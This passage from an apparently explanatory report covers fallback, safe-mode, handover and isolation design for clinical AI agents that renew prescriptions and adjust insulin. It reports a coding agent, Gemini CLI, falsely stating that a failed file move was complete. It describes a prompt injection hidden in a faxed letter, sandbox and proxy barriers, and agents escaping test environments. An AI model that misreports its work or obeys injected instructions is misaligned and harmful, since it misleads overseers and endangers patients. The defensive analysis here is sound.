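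Reviewing 24 trips a day at five minutes each takes two hours, which a hospital can staff. The greater danger is that reviewers come to expect false alarms and dismiss trips as routinely as clinicians override pump alerts. False trips can also harm patients directly, by delaying a prescription renewal or interrupting insulin.

Waiting for a second abnormal reading removes many false trips but delays the switch. For the infusion agent, one more reading takes five minutes, during which glucose can fall by another 0.25 mmol/L, so the switching threshold has to rise from 5.25 to 5.5 mmol/L. More patients will reach the higher threshold, which offsets some of the reduction in false trips.

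Missed cases are hard to count. Every two days, the trigger misses one unsafe action among nearly 2,000 actions that did not set it off. A pharmacist who checked a random 100 of these actions a day would find a missed case about once every 20 days. A claimed sensitivity of 90% may therefore be based on very few missed cases.

### Setting thresholds by severity

The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let H be the harm of letting an unsafe action through, C the harm of a false trip, and p the probability that the action is unsafe. Tripping does less harm on average when

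p > C / (C + H)

The ratios below are invented, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Action | Harm of a miss compared with a false trip | Trip when the chance of being unsafe exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a cholesterol tablet | 9 times | 10% |
| Renew spironolactone | 99 times | 1% |
| Raise insulin while glucose is falling | 999 times | 0.1% |

A single threshold for the whole agent would be too strict for the first action or too lax for the last. Freyer and colleagues likewise argue that a threshold should be based on the errors among accepted answers and the consequences of those errors for the task.

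The formula assumes that p is accurate, but the evidence on confidence gives little reason to trust low values of p. A system that is right 89% of the time when it reports 98% confidence cannot distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Thresholds for the most dangerous actions should therefore use physical measurements where possible, such as a glucose of 5.25 and falling. Estimated probabilities can help to sort the milder actions.

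Severity should also determine how much a trip stops. Zheng and colleagues distinguish blocking a single action from transferring control. One odd prescription justifies holding that prescription, whereas a renamed potassium field justifies stopping every renewal that depends on potassium. The harm of a false trip, C, depends on what the safe mode does to the patient. If a trip only sends a nurse to do a fingerstick, the hospital can set the threshold low and tolerate many false alarms. If it stops the insulin of a patient with type 1 diabetes, each false alarm does more harm. The hospital can combine the two responses by sending the nurse when glucose falls to 6.0 and stopping the pump at 5.25.

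## Falling back, handing over to clinicians and restarting

When a trigger trips, the gateway carries out the fallback in a fixed order:

1. It freezes new actions, refusing every order, message or rate change that the agent requests.
2. It settles actions that the agent has begun but not finished.
3. It puts the agent into a safe mode.
4. It alerts a named person.
5. It records what happened.

An insulin pump needs a rate at every moment, so the gateway has to freeze the infusion agent's commands and start the physician's preset rate at the same time. The renewal agent can stay frozen for several minutes while the gateway carries out the other steps.

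The record should include the reading or count that tripped the trigger, the data the agent was using, its latest actions, and the versions of the model and the gateway's rules. Staff will need this information to find the cause, because the trigger shows only that something is wrong. For example, dose increases might double as a share of the renewal agent's actions because of a new guideline, a software update or an unusual group of patients.

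### Settling half-done actions

A gateway that blocks everything can itself cause harm by stopping an agent partway through a task. Suppose the renewal agent is doubling a patient's dose of metoprolol, a beta blocker. It issues a new prescription, cancels the old one and messages the patient. If the freeze comes after the first step, the patient has two active prescriptions and may take three times the old dose. If the agent cancels the old prescription first, the freeze can leave the patient with none, and stopping a beta blocker suddenly is dangerous.

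To avoid this, the gateway can keep a journal. It writes down all the steps of a task before the first one runs, and ticks off each step when the receiving system confirms it. The hospital decides in advance what the gateway should do at each point where the task might stop:

| Where the task stopped | Danger | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| New prescription issued, old one still active | Patient takes both | Cancels the new one if the pharmacy has not dispensed it; otherwise calls a pharmacist |
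| Old prescription cancelled, new one not issued | Patient runs out | Restores the old prescription |
| Both steps done, patient not told | Patient combines old and new tablets | Asks a pharmacist to telephone the patient |
| Order sent, no confirmation received | Nobody knows whether the prescription exists | Checks with the pharmacy's system before doing anything else |

The gateway usually restores the old prescription, because the agent's decision to change it is now in doubt. Some steps cannot be reversed. If the patient has already read a message about the new dose, for example, someone has to talk to them.

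The agent should not carry out its own recovery. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It destroyed the files by moving each one to a place that did not exist, then reported that this stage was complete. When the user asked it to undo the move, it could not, because it was working from a false account of what it had done. The story comes from one user's post, since deleted. Still, an agent that has lost track of its actions is a poor choice to repair them. Vanlightly argues for recovery systems that do not depend on the agent.

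Insulin pumps have the same problem with unconfirmed commands. A controller that orders 2 units and receives no reply cannot safely repeat the order or assume the pump delivered the insulin. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) recommends that the software query the pump for the amount delivered. Without that figure, the software cannot calculate how much insulin is still active in the body. If it cannot communicate reliably with the pump, automatic control has to end.

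### Four grades of safe mode

A safe mode can remove some or all of the agent's functions. In the three strictest grades below, the insulin pump runs at the physician's preset rate unless a nurse changes it.

| Safe mode | What the renewal agent can do | What the infusion agent can do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced permissions | Issue one-week supplies of unchanged prescriptions, except for drugs connected with the fault | Make small rate changes within a narrow range | The fault affects known drugs or data, and the rest is sound |
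| Drafts only | Prepare orders for a pharmacist to sign | Suggest a rate for a nurse to enter | The data are sound, the agent's decisions are in doubt, and staff have time to review them |
| Read only | Collect the medication list and recent results | Show the glucose trend and past insulin doses | The agent's suggestions could mislead people |
| Off | Nothing | Nothing | Someone may have taken control of the agent, or it is overloading other systems |

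The renamed potassium field warrants reduced permissions, because the fault affects only drugs that depend on potassium. If the agent starts increasing doses more often without explanation, it should be restricted to drafts only, or to something stricter.

In drafts-only mode, people have to check suggestions from an agent that has just shown signs of failing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, incorrect advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. Having the pharmacist decide before seeing the draft may help, although that removes most of the time saved.

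Stricter modes also create more work for clinicians. Suppose that under reduced permissions the renewal agent leaves them 600 of its 2,000 daily requests, and that these are harder than average and take four minutes each. That is 40 hours of work a day. In drafts-only mode, reviewing and signing all 2,000 drafts at two minutes each takes 67 hours. Handling every request without the agent takes the 100 hours calculated earlier. If a hospital chooses drafts-only mode without 67 hours of staff time a day, clinicians will sign some drafts without reviewing them.

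Most safe modes are safe only for a limited time. *Communication and Synchronization of Distributed Medical Models* (2017) distinguishes a *transient safe state*, which becomes dangerous if it lasts too long, from an *open-loop safe state*, which stays safe for the whole procedure. In its example, treatment with a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke is a transient safe state. If communication fails during treatment, the software moves to general assessment, which has no time limit. A one-week supply of tablets and a preset insulin rate are transient, so the gateway needs an expiry time for each and a plan for what happens then.

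Medtronic's MiniMed insulin system has a temporary mode of this kind, called Safe Basal. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial in adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, reports that participants spent more than 94% of the time under automatic control and left it 1.2 times a week on average. Safe Basal gives people time to calibrate the sensor or replace an expired one, but about 0.5 of the 1.2 weekly exits happened because the mode ran out before anyone had done so.

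### Returning to a preset insulin rate

The home trial by Bally and colleagues combined several layers of fallback. A phone sends the pump a new insulin rate every ten minutes. The controller suspends insulin at a glucose reading of 4.3 mmol/L or less, the pump returns to its preset rate within 30 minutes of losing the sensor, and the pump can suspend insulin by itself if the phone fails.

A later protocol for children and adolescents, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, uses the same 30-minute rule when the phone is out of range. The pump suspends insulin on its own at 3.9 mmol/L, below the controller's threshold of 4.3, so it normally acts only if the controller has failed to. If the sensor is lost, neither the pump nor the controller can respond to low glucose, so the patient depends on the preset rate. Families can also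 call a helpline at any hour.

These protocols describe what the designers planned, and the MiniMed trial gives some evidence that such fallbacks are tolerable. Participants left automatic control more than once a week, but none developed ketoacidosis, and the only severe episode of low glucose came before the study phase began. The participants were at home, knew their own diabetes and could take over themselves.

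The preset rate may still be wrong. Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, examined about 45 days of glucose and insulin data from each of 12 adults with type 1 diabetes. They removed the periods around large glucose peaks, which mostly follow meals, and measured how much glucose changed in each remaining hour. Glucose should stay level in those hours if the preset rate is correct, but the hourly changes ranged from a fall of 25.5 mg/dL to a rise of 46 mg/dL (about 1.4 and 2.6 mmol/L). At the fastest rate of fall, a patient who started at 6.0 mmol/L would reach 3.2 mmol/L in two hours.

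Gasca Garcia and colleagues link 99.3% of the hourly values to incorrect settings, but that figure means little because glucose almost never stays exactly level. The size of the largest changes is a concern. They warn that a patient whose closed-loop system returns to a poorly chosen preset rate may have persistently high or low glucose. Clinicians often leave preset rates unchanged for months between visits. Automatic control can also hide a bad preset, because it corrects the rate all day and nobody sees what the preset would have done.

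On a hospital ward, preset settings can become outdated within a day. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, guidance from the Joint British Diabetes Societies, recommends that unwell patients' own closed-loop systems be switched to manual mode, because these patients' insulin needs can change quickly. In manual mode, the patient and the diabetes team are responsible for adjusting the settings, so switching is safer only if they do it.

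For the infusion agent, the gateway can compare the preset with the average rate over the past six hours. Suppose a physician orders a preset of 1.5 units an hour, and the patient then starts a steroid and needs 4. The gateway should alert the physician to review the preset while the agent is still working. It should not copy the agent's recent average into the preset automatically, because a faulty sensor could have produced that average.

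For drugs that maintain blood pressure, the preferred fallback is the last rate from before the fault, and the main danger is holding it too long. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, consider it acceptable to rely on the last measured pressure during very short gaps in measurement, but hazardous during long ones. For systems that measure pressure with an arm cuff, they recommend notifying a clinician after two missed measurements. These failures are common enough to plan for. In one early system, monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the cuff. Manual control also has limits. Felippe and colleagues cite observations that norepinephrine infusions are outside the target range about half the time under current practice.

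### Command lists and interlocks

A device needs to have instructions in advance for what to do if it loses contact with its controller. Researchers worked out a way to provide them in operating rooms with an *integrated clinical environment*, in which a central computer called the supervisor coordinates devices from different manufacturers.

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for the Safe Interoperability of Medical Devices*, use the example of laser surgery in the airway. A laser can start a fire if the ventilator is supplying concentrated oxygen. They cite an estimate of about 100 such fires a year in US hospitals, with about 20 serious injuries and one or two deaths. Their system enforces three rules:

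- The laser may fire only after the ventilator has blocked the oxygen for at least half a second.
- The ventilator may open the oxygen only when the laser is completely off.
- The ventilator must open the oxygen if the patient's blood oxygen falls below a set level.

Every 200 milliseconds, the supervisor sends each device a list of commands for the coming rounds. The device carries out the first command and reports back. If the next message does not arrive, the device carries out the next command on its previous list. The last command on the list puts the device in a fail-safe mode, where it stays until contact returns. This mode is "off" for the laser and "oxygen open" for the ventilator.

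The lists have to end in the right order. In one example, the ventilator's list would turn on the oxygen in round 29, so the laser's list starts switching the laser off in round 28. If the network fails completely, the laser is off by the time oxygen flows.

Losing only one message is harder to handle. Suppose the surgeon has finished, and in the same round the supervisor instructs the laser to switch off and the ventilator to supply oxygen. If the laser's message is lost, the laser follows its old list, which still permits firing, while the ventilator supplies oxygen. Kim and colleagues add a filter that checks every combination of delivered and lost messages. In this case, it would hold back the ventilator's new list until a later round.

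Zhao and Yang (2017), in *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments*, doubt that such a filter removes the danger completely. They consider it impossible to guarantee that several devices receive their commands together over a network that sometimes delays messages. Their solution is never to send interlocked commands in the same round:

| Stage | Ventilator | Laser | Condition for the next stage |
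|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block oxygen | Stay off | Ventilator confirms, and half a second passes |
| 2 | Keep oxygen blocked | Allow firing | Surgeon finishes, or blood oxygen gets too low |
| 3 | Keep oxygen blocked | Switch off | Laser confirms that it is off |
| 4 | Open oxygen | Stay off | None |

If a message is lost, the supervisor waits for the missing confirmation. This delay matters most at stage 3, when the patient is short of oxygen. The lists limit the delay because a disconnected laser reaches "off" by itself.

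The length of the list determines how long a device can follow an outdated plan. With about ten commands, the device enters its fail-safe mode after two seconds, and with 30, after six. Shorter lists interrupt surgery more often. Kim and colleagues ran a prototype with the shorter list for nine hours. It lost 0.24% of messages and entered the fail-safe mode once, after 11 losses in a row. That would be practically impossible if messages were lost independently, so the losses must have come in clusters, as they do when something blocks a radio signal.

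The same method would suit the infusion agent. With each new rate, the agent could send the pump a list of rates for the next 15 minutes, followed by the physician's preset. The gateway would check the whole list before the pump accepted it. But Kim and colleagues require the fail-safe modes to be safe whatever the patient's condition. No insulin rate meets that standard, so the list can end in a preset only if a nurse will come to the patient.

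The gateway can also interlock prescriptions. When a patient changes from warfarin to apixaban, another blood thinner, clinicians stop the warfarin first and start apixaban only after a blood test shows that the warfarin's effect has fallen far enough. If the renewal agent sends the warfarin cancellation and the apixaban order together and the cancellation fails, the patient may take both drugs and bleed. The gateway should hold the apixaban order until it has both the cancellation and the test result. It needs a deadline for the test, because a patient who waits too long without either drug may have a stroke.

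### Handover as a capacity problem

Under reduced permissions, the renewal agent leaves clinicians 600 requests a day, which take 40 hours at four minutes each. If the hospital has two clinicians on standby, each working eight hours a day, they can clear 240 requests and the backlog grows by 360 a day. The hospital would need five clinicians to keep up.

If the clinicians work through requests in order of arrival, 720 are waiting after two days, which is three days' work. A patient who asks then and has two days of tablets left will run out before anyone reads the request. The queue should therefore be in order of time to harm, which for a renewal is roughly

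time to harm = days of tablets left + days the patient can safely miss

Patients who can safely wait the least time for a refill should come first. A patient who has two days of cholesterol tablets left and could safely miss two weeks can wait 16 days, while a patient who has three days of an epilepsy drug left and cannot safely miss any doses can wait only three. The gateway can calculate these limits from pharmacy records and a table that pharmacists have prepared. The agent should not set the order, because its judgment is in doubt.

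Suppose 200 of the 600 daily requests have a time to harm of less than a week and the other 400 have at least two weeks. The two clinicians can then handle all 200 urgent requests on the day they arrive, plus 40 others. This works for about two weeks, and then hundreds of postponed requests start to become urgent each day. By then the hospital needs either a working agent or more clinicians.

Patients whose prescriptions the agent has already changed belong in the same queue. Someone who was prescribed too high a dose yesterday has plenty of tablets and has not asked for anything, but may be in more danger than any patient who has made a request.

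For the infusion agent, the shortage appears within the first hour. If all 40 patients need a five-minute glucose check every hour, the checks take 200 minutes of nursing time per hour, which would fully occupy more than three nurses. The hospital can control this by limiting how many patients the agent treats at once. If it can free only two nurses, the agent should treat no more than 24 patients.

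Clinicians also need enough information to continue the treatment. Blauw and colleagues say that a patient who takes over from an automatic system must be able to see how much insulin it has given. A nurse who takes over from the infusion agent needs the same history, the latest glucose value and its reliability, the reason for the fallback, and the time of the next check. For a renewal, the clinician needs the patient's original request, every step the agent completed and any step it left unfinished.

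### Alarms that nobody answers

Staff hear the alert that starts a handover among many others. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 device alarms per intensive-care patient per day. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms require any action. Staff who hear so many alarms become less responsive to them, which researchers call *alarm fatigue*.

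*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months and drew on interviews with 20 staff. In the two larger departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. The response to severe alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and the response to less severe ones slowed by one second for about every five. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false or whether the delays harmed anyone.

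About 85% of the alarms were technical, with causes such as a loose electrode. Staff could easily mistake an alert that the infusion agent has lost its glucose sensor for one of these, even though the patient no longer has automatic control. If nobody responds within a few minutes, the hospital should give that alert the priority of a clinical emergency.

Staff in the Swedish departments also said it was unclear who was responsible for alarms. Most thought the whole team was, and one physician said that people may ignore an alarm because they assume someone else will deal with it. Fallback alerts therefore need a named recipient and a backup, as do requests to exceed a limit. Training alone helps less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a before-and-after study in intensive care, nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before training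 and 53% afterwards.

Even a good fallback generates regular alerts. If the 40 ward patients left automatic control as often as the participants in the MiniMed trial, the hospital would have 48 exits a week, or about seven a day. A quarter of the exits in that trial happened overnight. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, which covers 4,120 users, reports a slightly lower rate of 0.9 exits per user each week, with 0.4 started by the system and 0.5 by the user.

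### Knowing who is in control

*Mode confusion* occurs when a person misunderstands what an automatic system is doing. A nurse may see the pump running at 2 units an hour and assume that the agent is adjusting it, when it is really running at the preset rate and depends on hourly checks. A nurse may also assume that the agent is off when it is still adjusting the pump, and change the rate by hand, only for the agent to change it back five minutes later.

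Most of what is known here is design advice, and there are few measurements. Blauw and colleagues say it must be very clear to the patient whether automatic control is working. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a review of automatic blood-pressure controllers, recommends showing staff whether everything is normal and giving specific alerts when it is not. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses the term "exit criteria" for the information a device gives the user when an automatic mode ends.

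Staff can overlook a display, so the gateway should also enforce who is in control. It can record one controller for each patient, either the agent or a named nurse, and block the agent's commands while the nurse has control. The nurse could take control by entering a fresh glucose reading, which shows that someone has been to the bedside. The alert continues until the nurse enters that reading.

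### Loss of skill

Handover depends on clinicians still being able to do the work. The best evidence on whether they keep their skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez describes a Polish before-and-after study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures performed without AI. The share of these procedures that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before AI came into routine use to 22.4% afterward. Sánchez treats this as a signal of lost skill, not proof, because other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

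Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They counted the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
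| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study found no significant loss of skill in either group. It is stronger than the Polish study because it was planned in advance and followed the same people, but it does not rule out a meaningful loss. For experienced endoscopists, its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The data on inexperienced endoscopists are also limited, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed.

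In both studies, endoscopists continued to perform every procedure themselves. The renewal agent takes over the whole task, so pharmacists and physicians would get much less practice, and their loss of skill could be greater. A hospital can preserve some practice by sending a random 5% of requests to clinicians. At 2,000 requests a day, they would handle 100, which takes five hours at three minutes each. The clinicians' decisions also provide a regular check on the agent's.

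### When the agent may restart

FDA's guidance uses the term "entrance criteria" for the information about the patient, the device and the surroundings that a closed-loop device needs before automatic control begins. Before returning an agent to regular use after a fallback, the hospital should also find the cause, check the patients who may be affected, and run the agent in a limited trial. A person should then decide whether to return it to regular use.

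To confirm the cause, engineers can run the saved inputs through the old version, which should reproduce the fault, and the repaired version, which should not. A language model's output may vary between runs on the same input, so engineers need to repeat the test. If they can't find the cause, the hospital can restart the unaffected functions and leave the suspect one off.

The search for affected patients has to go back to when the fault began, which may be long before the trigger tripped. If the renamed potassium field went unnoticed for two weeks, the 42 endangered patients calculated earlier are among 840 spironolactone renewals. Reviewing all 840 at four minutes each would take 56 hours from clinicians who are already short of time. Blood tests should go first to patients with kidney disease or a previous high potassium result. Wrong entries may also have spread to other systems, which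 the next section covers.

For the limited trial, the agent can draft orders but not place them, while a pharmacist checks every order of the type that went wrong. If 300 in a row are free of the fault, its true rate is probably below 1%. At 60 spironolactone renewals a day, checking 300 takes five days.

The requests that build up during a fallback are also a hazard. After five days, 1,800 may be waiting, and clinicians may have dealt with some by telephone without closing them. The agent should discard its earlier plans, read each record again and take new requests first. The action budgets should stay in force, even though they will slow the work.

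Restarting the infusion agent takes minutes, but the nurse has to confirm that the sensor agrees with a fingerstick and that the insulin line is in place. The gateway also needs a record of all insulin given during the fallback. Otherwise the agent may dose the patient as if none of that insulin were still active.

The person who decides whether to restart the agent should have the authority to refuse. A manager with 1,800 requests waiting will be under pressure to accept a weak explanation of the cause. It would be safer if an engineer presented the evidence and a senior clinician outside that service made the decision.

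### Automatic or manual reset

Requiring a person for every restart would also harm patients. If a sensor loses its signal for 20 minutes at 3 a.m. and nobody is free until 7, the patient spends four hours on a preset rate that may be wrong. Automated insulin systems therefore allow some automatic restarts. In Bally and colleagues' system, the pump follows its own rules for resuming insulin after suspending it for low glucose. For planned interruptions, such as changing a sensor, Blauw and colleagues accept either an automatic restart or a prompt to the patient.

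An automatic reset is reasonable when the cause is known, lies outside the agent and has measurably ended. A sensor signal that was lost and has returned meets all three conditions. A sudden rise in the number of dose increases does not, because freezing the agent may be enough to stop the trigger from tripping.

| Reason for the fallback | Reset |
|---|---|
| Glucose signal lost, then restored | Automatic after 30 minutes of valid readings, at most twice a day |
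| Sensor disagrees with a fingerstick | Manual, by the nurse at the bedside |
| Laboratory connection lost, then restored | Automatic, once the gateway has received the missing results |
| Unexplained rise in dose increases | Manual, after a limited trial |
| Agent's login possibly stolen | Manual, by the security team and a senior clinician |

The waiting period and the daily limit prevent rapid switching between the agent and the preset. Without them, a loose sensor connection could cause a switch every few minutes, and nobody would know which was in control. A third loss of signal in a day suggests a problem that someone should investigate.

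Manual reset fails if it becomes a habit. On the Therac-25, the radiation machine described earlier, the operator could resume treatment after some faults by pressing a single key, up to five times before the machine required a full restart. Faults were frequent and usually harmless, so operators got used to pressing the key. At the hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator pressed it after an unfamiliar error message, and the patient received a second overdose. The reset screen for the infusion agent should therefore require information that the clinician can get only by doing the check, such as the fingerstick value.

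## Isolating the agent from other systems and agents

A safe mode stops the renewal agent from taking new actions, but other systems may already have copied its mistakes. Isolation limits how far a fault can spread before anyone notices it. Faults spread through software and network connections, entries in the shared health record, and components that several systems use, such as an AI model or a security program.

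### Barriers around the agent's software

The renewal agent runs on a computer that also holds files, passwords and connections to other systems. If the agent can run any command there, a bug could make it overwrite another agent's settings. An attacker could also use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a faxed letter could include an instruction to cancel the patient's warfarin and send the medication list to an outside address. A language model receives the hospital's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

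*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes four barriers for nine agents at a health care technology company. Maiti works for the company and runs a firm that sells security services, and so has an interest in the design looking successful. The agents did work such as software development, operations and security auditing rather than prescribing, but a hospital could use the same barriers.

A *sandbox* is a closed environment in which the agent runs. A separate program intercepts the agent's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file, and refuses any that reach outside the sandbox. This makes reading files 20% to 40% slower and adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the AI model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Neither delay would matter to an infusion agent that makes a decision every five minutes.

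A *credential proxy* is a small program that runs beside the agent and keeps passwords and digital keys away from it. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key, forwards it and returns the answer. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still make any request that the proxy allows. The renewal agent's proxy should therefore open only the records of patients with a request waiting, about 2,000 a day. Only the gateway should hold the key that writes prescriptions.

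Network rules list the permitted destinations, and block and log every other connection. The renewal agent might need to reach only its proxy, the gateway and the company that runs its model. The list needs updating because internet services change their IP addresses and developers ask for exceptions. The list also controls only where data go, so an agent with permission to message patients can still send one patient's results to another.

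Finally, software *labels untrusted text*. It attaches verified information about the sender to each message, marks letters, quoted messages and tool output as untrusted, and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. Maiti considers this the most brittle barrier because it works only if the model complies. The other three work even when the model follows a hidden instruction. If the model follows the faxed letter despite the label, the network rules still block the outside address, and the gateway can send any cancellation of a blood thinner to a pharmacist.

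Maiti reports results from 90 days, but the dated steps run only from February 3 to March 11, 2026, and the company was still moving toward the full design. The results are therefore better evidence about poorly protected agents than about how well the barriers work. An audit on March 11 found four serious problems on three of the nine machines. One agent's startup file contained 12 keys, another's contained a key to the cloud service that runs the model, and on two machines any program could read a file of stored credentials. Automated procedures fixed all four that day, but several less serious problems remained open. The machines ran different software versions, so a protection added to one could be missing from another.

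Maiti argues, without testing it, that the design directly addresses nine of eleven published attack patterns. Red-team researchers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, have shown that unsafe practices can spread from one agent to another. In September, Law360's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Healthcare Braces For Impact* reported that AI agents had broken out of their test environments in 2026.

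The auditor was an AI agent that could log in to all nine machines, so anyone who took it over could reach the whole group. Maiti restricted its permissions and kept its activity logs where it could not change them. A simpler remedy, which Maiti also raises, is to scan with an ordinary program and let a separate system make repairs. Hospitals should be equally careful with any agent that supervises other agents or assigns them work, since its connections bypass the barriers between them.

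### Agents that staff run without approval

These barriers cover only the agents a hospital knows about. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 151 health care leaders by Paubox, a vendor. Nearly nine in ten said AI-written code normally gets a security or compliance check before anyone uses it on patient data. Yet 70% had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security. Both can be true because reviewers see only what people submit. More than half also said AI-generated code had contributed to passwords or keys being written directly into code.

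A pharmacist might use a coding assistant to build a script that answers refill requests through the pharmacist's own login. The record would then list the pharmacist as the author of each prescription. The orders would bypass the gateway, so they wouldn't count toward any action budget. If the hospital froze the renewal agent because of a fault in its model, the script would keep running, possibly with the same model and fault.

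An unapproved agent may run outside the hospital's computers, where a sandbox on the hospital's servers can't contain it. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter meeting agent joined a hospital physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

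Hospitals can look for staff accounts with activity that looks automated, such as opening 300 records an hour or working all night without a pause. They can also configure the record system to accept automated orders only from registered software. Sean Kelly, the chief medical officer of Imprivata, the access-control company whose survey appears earlier, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time. A credential that works for one patient for ten minutes would be of little use to a homemade script. Most hospitals would have to change their systems to do this. In the Imprivata survey, only 17% of executives thought their current methods of managing identity were sufficient without changes (Gliadkovskaya, 2026, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*).

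Staff often build these tools to save time, so an outright ban would probably make some of the tools harder to find. A quick approval process would give staff a reason to report them.

### How one wrong allergy entry spreads

Even well-separated agents can affect one another if they share a health record, because one agent's error can become another's input. *AI agents are rapidly spreading in health care, but validation is lacking* (Ross, 2026) reports that Epic, for example, offers one agent that drafts notes, one that helps collect bills and one that answers patients' questions.

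The error may begin with a *scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to find and verify errors in the 565 notes. They found at least one verified error in 31.3% of the notes. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication lists. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Another note listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. That error could lead a renewal agent to renew a drug the patient never took.

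The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the standard of review. Under different standards, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained a verified error. The scribes also had no patient record to draw on, which inflated the counts of some errors, such as invented names. But a physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

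Now suppose a busy physician signs the note with the false aspirin allergy, and the patient has a coronary stent and takes aspirin to keep it open. The later steps in this table are invented:

| System | What it does with the false allergy | What could stop the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Writes it in the visit note | The allergy stays a draft until someone asks the patient |
| Record-keeping agent | Copies it to the coded allergy list | The agent has no permission to write to that list |
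| Renewal agent | Declines the patient's aspirin | An unconfirmed allergy goes to a pharmacist |
| Messaging agent | Tells the patient to avoid aspirin | The agent may use only confirmed allergies |
| Summary agent | Repeats it in a letter to another hospital | The letter carries the original source and draft status |

At the next visit, the patient mentions the allergy because of the message, and a scribe records it as the patient's own report. The error from one inaudible answer now appears in the note, the allergy list, the letter and the patient's own account, and a reader could easily mistake these for independent sources. If the gateway treats every coded allergy as a hard limit, it will block any later order for aspirin, and the stent may clot.

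Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured one part of this process, the copying of a claim from one AI-written text into another. They had one language model add a diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to records from 300 hospital admissions that did not contain it. A second model then summarized each record. Its summaries repeated 24.6% of the added diagnoses that commonly occur with the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The usual measures of summary quality did not detectably change, so a hospital that monitored only those measures would have missed the problem.

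The models nearly always kept the wording tentative, and they stated a diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged only 14 of the additions to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summaries, and five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Repeated summarizing gives an error more chances to survive. If four agents each summarize the original record and each has a 25% chance of repeating a claim, the chance that at least one repeats it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, assuming they err independently.

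A case in London shows that such errors can reach a patient. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who went to hospital with tonsillitis. Annie, a tool made by Anima Health, produced a summary that described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". A staff member noticed the errors and began correcting them, but accidentally saved the original version. The man was later invited to diabetic eye screening, apparently because of the false diagnosis. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at an unrelated blood test. When the man obtained his full record, he learned the source of the error from the entry's label, "generated by Annie AI".

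### Containing and correcting a wrong entry

Clinicians can see an entry with *draft status*, but other agents cannot treat it as fact until someone confirms it. Hiding drafts would be dangerous, since a newly recorded penicillin allergy may be real. The safest rule depends on the action the agent is considering. An unconfirmed penicillin allergy is a good reason to hold a new penicillin prescription, but an unconfirmed aspirin allergy does not justify stopping aspirin that a patient has taken safely for years. In both cases a pharmacist should ask the patient about the allergy.

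If scribes produce 500 new allergy entries a week and each takes two minutes to check, staff will spend about 17 hours a week confirming them. The London case shows that a required review can fail because of one wrong click. The record system could reduce that risk by requiring the reviewer to answer a specific question, such as what reaction the patient had, before an allergy loses its draft status.

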